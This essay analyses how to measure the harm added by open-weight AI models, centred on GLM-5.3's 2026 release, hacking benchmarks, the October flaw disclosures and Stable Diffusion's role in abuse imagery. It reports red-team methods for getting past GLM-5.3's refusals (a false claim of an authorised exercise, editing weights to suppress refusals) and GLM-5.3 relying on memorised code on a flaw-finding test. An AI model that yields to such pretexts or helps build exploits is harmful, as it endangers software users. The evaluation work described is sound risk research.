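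With AI models, the strength of a trace depends on what investigators recover. A model file on a seized laptop shows only that the owner had it. Saved prompts and outputs that match the scam messages show that the offender used the model for the crime, and their dates show at what stage. Malware can also show that a model was used. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described a program called LAMEHUG that contained written instructions for Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and sent them to a hosted copy. The attackers certainly used the model, but it supplied commands for listing details of the infected computer and gathering documents. Programmers have written such commands by hand for decades, so the attack would very probably have worked without the model.

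Investigators could learn more by running the recovered prompts on the alternatives the offender had at the time, including older open models and closed services. If those work equally well, the new model added little to that crime. If they all fail, and the offender clearly lacked the skill to commit the crime without AI help, the case that the model mattered is much stronger. It still isn't conclusive, because without the model the offender might have hired someone or chosen an easier crime.

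A model can't directly add more crimes than offenders commit with it, so a complete count of the crimes traced to it would at least give an upper limit. No such count exists, and crimes committed with private copies are the most likely to be missed.

### Testing a model before its release

Developers can also test what a model adds before releasing it. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained gpt-oss further to bring out its most dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, and compared the result with existing open and closed models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The further-trained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially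 extend what such models could do. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the models.

Unlike methods that rely on release dates, this comparison lets testers hold the task constant and change only the model, so o3-mini or a busy news week can't distort the result. It also addresses marginal risk directly. However, OpenAI had a stake in the outcome, and other companies' models have advanced considerably since.

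However, a capability score does not predict how much harm a model will cause. Suppose a new model completes 60% of the steps in some fraud and the best older one completes 50%. Fraud could double if the extra steps include the one that used to stop most amateurs, but it may not rise at all if what criminals lack is victims to contact rather than technical help. The effect depends on how many people want to commit the fraud, how many of them use the model, and how strong the defences are, and the test measures none of these.

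Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models is more informative than comparing it with o3. The fact that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 is reassuring only to the extent that offenders can get o3 to help them. Where o3's safeguards hold, gpt-oss may add more harm than o3 despite being weaker, because anyone can retrain it.

### Why image generators are a better case

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in August 2022. OpenAI's closed rival, DALL-E 2, was already attracting users, but OpenAI had removed the most explicit images from its training data and blocked sexual requests. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that users could switch off. Improvements to DALL-E are therefore very unlikely to have caused a rise in AI-made sexual images. Tracing these images to the model that made them is also more informative than doing the same for most crimes, because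 offenders had few good substitutes for Stable Diffusion.

Hotline data confirm that the problem is real but don't measure its size. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged almost 3,000 to be criminal under UK law. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. It began tracking that category only in 2023, months after Stable Diffusion's release, so it has no figures from before the release for comparison. The 14-fold rise may also reflect more scanning by companies, better labelling, and newer image generators.

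Nobody seems to have published a causal estimate of Stable Diffusion's effect on these images. A hotline could get closer to one by having the same analysts relabel a random sample of the material it received in each month since 2021, using the same rules throughout, which would supply the missing baseline. Videos could serve as controls for still images, because the first version of Stable Diffusion made only stills. The second version could serve as a rough placebo test, because Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of its training data before releasing it in November 2022. If still images jumped after the first release but not after the second, publicity about AI would be a less likely explanation.

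Analysts can no longer always tell a generated image from a photograph, which would make the relabelling less reliable. The second version also came out only three months after the first, when many offenders were probably still learning to use the original.

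## Judging a live claim about GLM-5.3

AI-made sexual images are a fairly clear case because the closed image generator of the day blocked them. Hacking is harder to study because several closed models could already find and exploit software flaws when Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026. Some people took a quiet September as a sign that others had overstated the danger of open weights, but the argument resumed after a run of serious flaws in October.

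### The sequence of events

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, only selected security partners could use it. The release date was therefore about 28 August, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the weights came out after the two weeks of testing.

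| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives selected defenders access |
| June | Zhipu publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| July | Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3 |
| 14 August | Zhipu announces GLM-5.3 |
| About 28 August | Zhipu publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own assessment |
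| 6 October | Nathan Lambert argues that little has visibly changed |
| 12 October | GitLab repairs the first of two maximum-severity flaws |
| 20–21 October | News of two critical PHP flaws leaks, and PHP's developers rush out a repair |
| 30 October | Lambert partly revises the argument, and Epoch AI publishes its Firefox experiment |
| 4 November | Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

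GLM-5.3 was out for about ten weeks before a strong open-weight rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro, appeared on 4 November. If Kimi K3.1 Pro would have come out then anyway, harm after that date is weak evidence about the effect of Zhipu's decision to release GLM-5.3, though it still matters for the combined effect of open-weight models.

### How capable GLM-5.3 was

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Anthropic tested the model on ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on known flaws in the Chrome browser. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built 50 complete exploits (working attacks on a flaw) in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

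The comparison with older open-weight models matters more for judging the release. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 never did. GLM-5.3 therefore looks like a real improvement on GLM-5.2, but Kimi K3 came out between them. Results from CAISI, published by its parent agency NIST, show that Kimi K3 was already better at hacking than GLM-5.2. The capability added on 28 August was the gap between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which was probably smaller than the gap between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2.

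Anthropic's testers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% of the time by claiming to be part of an authorised security exercise. Editing the weights to suppress refusals worked every time and cost about $4,400 in computing. None of these methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Blanco notes that the safeguard test ran no code, so it measured whether the model would help, not whether the attacks would have succeeded.

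The 64% figure affects which counterfactual a study should use. If Zhipu had offered GLM-5.3 only as a hosted service with the same safeguards, a simple lie would often have been enough to get help. Publishing the weights added privacy, permanence and a more reliable way around refusals. But a study that compared open release with no release would also count harm that a poorly guarded hosted service would have allowed.

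Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so outside tests are useful. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of 13 simulated attacks and completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Closed models had shown a similar progression since GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3 used code memorized during training in about 80% of the successful runs examined. Scores on such tests may therefore overstate how well it finds flaws in unfamiliar software.

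### Lambert's argument from a quiet September

In a post on 6 October, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview alarming, but that there was "little public evidence that much has changed" more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. He went further and argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought incidents would clearly have increased, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk.

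The first claim has some merit. If publishing these weights had been enough to bring down hospitals, banks and power grids within weeks, people would have noticed the attacks even without tracing them to GLM-5.3. A September without such attacks is good evidence against that scenario.

Blanco reported on 7 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is much weaker evidence against a moderate rise in harm than against a very large one. Suppose attackers had used the model's weights for 20 serious break-ins by then, 30% of break-ins had become public, and investigators could name the model in 5% of the public cases. The expected number of attributed attacks would be 20 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.3, with about a 74% chance of seeing none. With 200 break-ins, the expected number would be 3 and the chance of seeing none would fall to 5%. On these invented but plausible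 figures, the lack of attributed attacks would be strong evidence against hundreds of break-ins but almost no evidence against dozens.

Blanco also relays Lambert's point that public records attribute most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. But private use leaves no logs, so those records would probably look much the same even if open models did a good deal of harm.

The claim about April has a bigger problem, because it uses what happened after an August release to predict what would have happened after an April one. Defenders had almost five months between those dates to repair software, some of them using Mythos Preview, and those repairs could explain why September was quiet.

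Researchers could help test Lambert's claim by running GLM-5.3 on the April and late-August versions of the same 100 programs, on isolated machines. If it broke into 40 of the April versions and 15 of the August ones, the repairs would have made a large difference. If it broke into 40 and 38, Lambert's claim would look much more plausible. The memory that Irregular found complicates the comparison because GLM-5.3 may have seen some of the spring's repairs in training, which would make the April versions seem easier to break into than they were for an attacker at the time.

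According to Blanco, Lambert conceded in the post that he had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that it would take years to know the true answer.

### What the critics had predicted

Lambert said the leading opponents of open weights were making a falsifiable prediction that current models would cripple digital infrastructure and cause harm on a new scale. He later listed some of the statements he meant, all from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview. Anthropic had written that the fallout "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had expected chaos, because Mythos Preview would show attackers unknown flaws in essentially all software.

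These are strong warnings, and a reader could fairly take them to mean that trouble would be obvious. Wiblin's and Mowshowitz's fit Lambert's description best, but both concerned Mythos Preview in the wrong hands in April, before defenders had done much with it. As Lambert quotes them, none of the three warnings gives a date or a number, and Anthropic's "could be severe" is hardly a prediction. A quiet September after a late-August release doesn't refute any of them, although it should lower confidence in the most dramatic versions.

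The critics also have an argument that doesn't depend on an immediate wave of attacks. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds most criminals back. A private assistant could change their business by helping with many tasks, from breaking into a network to expanding access across it, with no company watching. Criminals would need time to reorganise their work around it. If that is right, the harm would build up over many months, and September was too early to look for it.

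Saxe nevertheless opposes restrictions. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 2026), he argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He adds that attackers have been able to use AI to deceive people for years, but it hasn't transformed their operations, so "the sky has not fallen". This is another argument from a quiet period, though years are better evidence than weeks. However, his evidence concerns deception, and exploiting software is a different skill.

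Fasano and colleagues' claim is more limited than the April warnings. They conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, and acknowledge that defenders can benefit too. Their tests support the part about capabilities well, but don't show how many more attacks would follow.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can risk waiting for evidence of criminal hacking, but not of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because hacking already happens every day and the damage would be visible and bounded. That may be reasonable, but it makes measurement more important, because waiting helps only if someone can recognise the evidence when it comes.

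### What the October disclosures count

The name "Black October" caught on in the week of 19 October, after a rush of critical flaws in widely used software. The best known were two in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists several others from about the same week, including flaws in GitLab, a platform for storing and sharing code.

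Critical disclosures surged about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's release. But a disclosure records a flaw, not an attack, and a flaw that defenders find first may never do any harm. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that one of the October flaws dated back 12 years. Disclosing that flaw made GitLab's users more vulnerable only by showing attackers where to look.

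According to Silcock, two security teams independently found the PHP flaws using the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. One team was at Calif, working in an OpenAI programme, and the other was at Wiz, which belongs to Google Cloud. An audit had flagged one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers set it aside because nobody could turn it into a working attack. So the most famous disclosures of Black October came from defenders using closed models, and GLM-5.3's weights don't explain the discovery.

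Their date was also partly accidental. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes an agreement to keep the flaws secret until 22 October, but a post on a public forum revealed their existence on the 20th, and PHP's developers brought the repair forward to the 21st. A one-day change hardly matters in monthly data, but secrecy periods can be far longer, typically 45 to 180 days in Ransbotham and Mitra's study of disclosure. With a secrecy period of that length, a flaw that became public on 20 October would have been reported to the software maker between 23 April and 5 September. Most of that range falls before the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

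Suppose defenders found 100 critical flaws a month until June and 200 a month from July, when they had better closed models, and published each one after 90 days. Disclosures would double in October, and a release in late August would look responsible. A flaw that someone found with GLM-5.3's weights on their first day would become public on 12 October after 45 days, but not until 26 November after 90. (Makers who repair a flaw quickly may publish earlier.)

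Some of the autumn's disclosures may still have come from GLM-5.3. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) relays Zhipu's report that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. If Zhipu reported them in August, many could have become public in October, but because the model found them before its weights were public, a closed GLM-5.3 would have led to the same disclosures. It is unknown how many of the October flaws were among these, or among the more than 10,000 that defenders found with Mythos Preview.

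Disclosures also lead to more disclosures, because more people examine a program once it is in the news. GitLab patched a flaw with the maximum severity score on 12 October and a second one later that month, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026). A statistical test that treated each flaw as an independent event would exaggerate how unusual that month was.

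### Attacks and the models behind them

A count of attacks would be a closer measure of harm, and there were some attacks in October. Silcock cites evidence that attackers were already exploiting the PHP flaws when the fix was released. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes an attempted attack on the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, an open-source operating system, whose developers rebuilt the server. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert cautions that the cryptocurrency industry has been hacked so often that it is a poor indicator of new harm.

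Nobody appears to have publicly established which AI model, if any, the attackers used in these cases. Knowing which tool found a flaw doesn't show how attackers exploited it, because a defender may discover the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol and a criminal may then exploit it with GLM-5.3, with another model, or by hand.

Two earlier GitLab flaws give a small comparison of how quickly attackers exploited flaws before and after the weights came out. On 20 August, about a week before the release, Arghire reported in *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* (2026) that attackers were already exploiting one flaw soon after it was disclosed. On 11 September, after the release, Arghire reported in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (2026) that attackers had needed only a day to exploit the other. Two flaws can't establish a trend, but they do show that rapid exploitation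 didn't begin with the release.

Attackers could get help from other AI models throughout. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were already free to download, and closed models were improving quickly. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, and that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Access restrictions would have kept many criminals away from the strongest closed models, but not from all of them. The hacker Uren describes had used earlier closed models despite such restrictions.

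The attacks may also come late. On 20 October, the security company Mallory counted about 1.5 million internet-facing computers whose PHP version was visible, and 59% had a version too old to receive the official fix. Some of these may not have been vulnerable, but those that were could remain open to attack for months, so a complete count of October's attacks could miss much of the eventual damage.

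### Lambert's partial revision

On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the earlier post but was no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a period of instability without exaggerating it. He distinguished between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down.

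That is a clearer standard than "fine", although it still doesn't include a number. If GLM-5.3 raised serious break-ins by 20%, Lambert could correctly say that he had expected an increase, and the critics that they had warned of one. Both sides would need to say how large a rise, over what period, would change their minds.

Lambert also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, and takes this as a sign that the system was working. That may be right, but the strain could also delay reports of the autumn's attacks.

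### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

On the same day, Epoch AI published direct evidence of what GLM-5.3 could do. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the patch gap, the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. During that time, anyone can read the fix and work out the flaw it corrects. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to find an attack.

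It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, a user could have lost private files just by visiting a web page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal might need less preparation, or might lack the skill to do it. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 had been spent. The six successes are also not independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October.

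The experiment showed that GLM-5.3 could carry out serious attacks, at least against Firefox, so a lack of capability doesn't explain the quiet September. If few attacks occurred, perhaps the reason was the preparation they required, the difficulty of finding victims, or criminals' slow adoption of new tools. There may also have been attacks that nobody reported.

The test doesn't show how much difference releasing GLM-5.3's weights made. The researchers didn't report running the same test on Kimi K3 or a closed model. They also used paid APIs rather than running their own copies, so a hosted GLM-5.3 with the same weak safeguards could presumably have done the same work even if its weights had not been released. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders.

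But the experiment suggests where to look for harm. If GLM-5.3 made patch-gap attacks easier, they should have risen after 28 August relative to attacks that don't benefit from reading a published patch, such as those using stolen passwords. Researchers might get weekly counts from decoy computers and browser makers' crash reports. Better closed models could cause the same rise, so researchers would also have to test which of those models help with such attacks despite their safeguards. This comparison would be much more informative than the number of flaws announced in October.

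### What would settle each claim

| Claim | Comparison it implies | Main rival explanation | Data that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's weights did little harm, because little changed in the first month | Harm since 28 August against harm without the weights | Attackers adopt tools slowly, and reports arrive late | Attacks dated by when they happened, counted after at least six months, with a range for the effect |
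| An open-weight Mythos Preview in April would have been "more or less fine" | Harm after an open release in April against harm under restricted access | Five months of repairs made the August release safer | GLM-5.3's success against April and August versions of the same software |
| Black October shows the danger of open weights | Disclosures in October against the number without GLM-5.3's weights | Defenders found the flaws with closed models, and secrecy periods set the dates | For each flaw, who found it, when, and with which model |
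| GLM-5.3 made attackers faster | Time from disclosure to first attack, with and without the weights | Attackers were already fast, and other models were improving | First-attack dates for similar flaws throughout 2026, with models identified from seized computers |
| GLM-5.3's weak safeguards gave attackers significantly more capability | What attackers can do with GLM-5.3 against what they could do with the alternatives | Kimi K3 or a poorly guarded closed service already offered much the same help | The same attack tasks run on every model that attackers could use in August |
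| GLM-5.3 makes patch-gap attacks cheap enough to increase harm | Patch-gap attacks with the weights against those without them | Closed models cause the same rise, or preparation remains too difficult | Weekly counts of patch-gap and other attacks, before and after 28 August |
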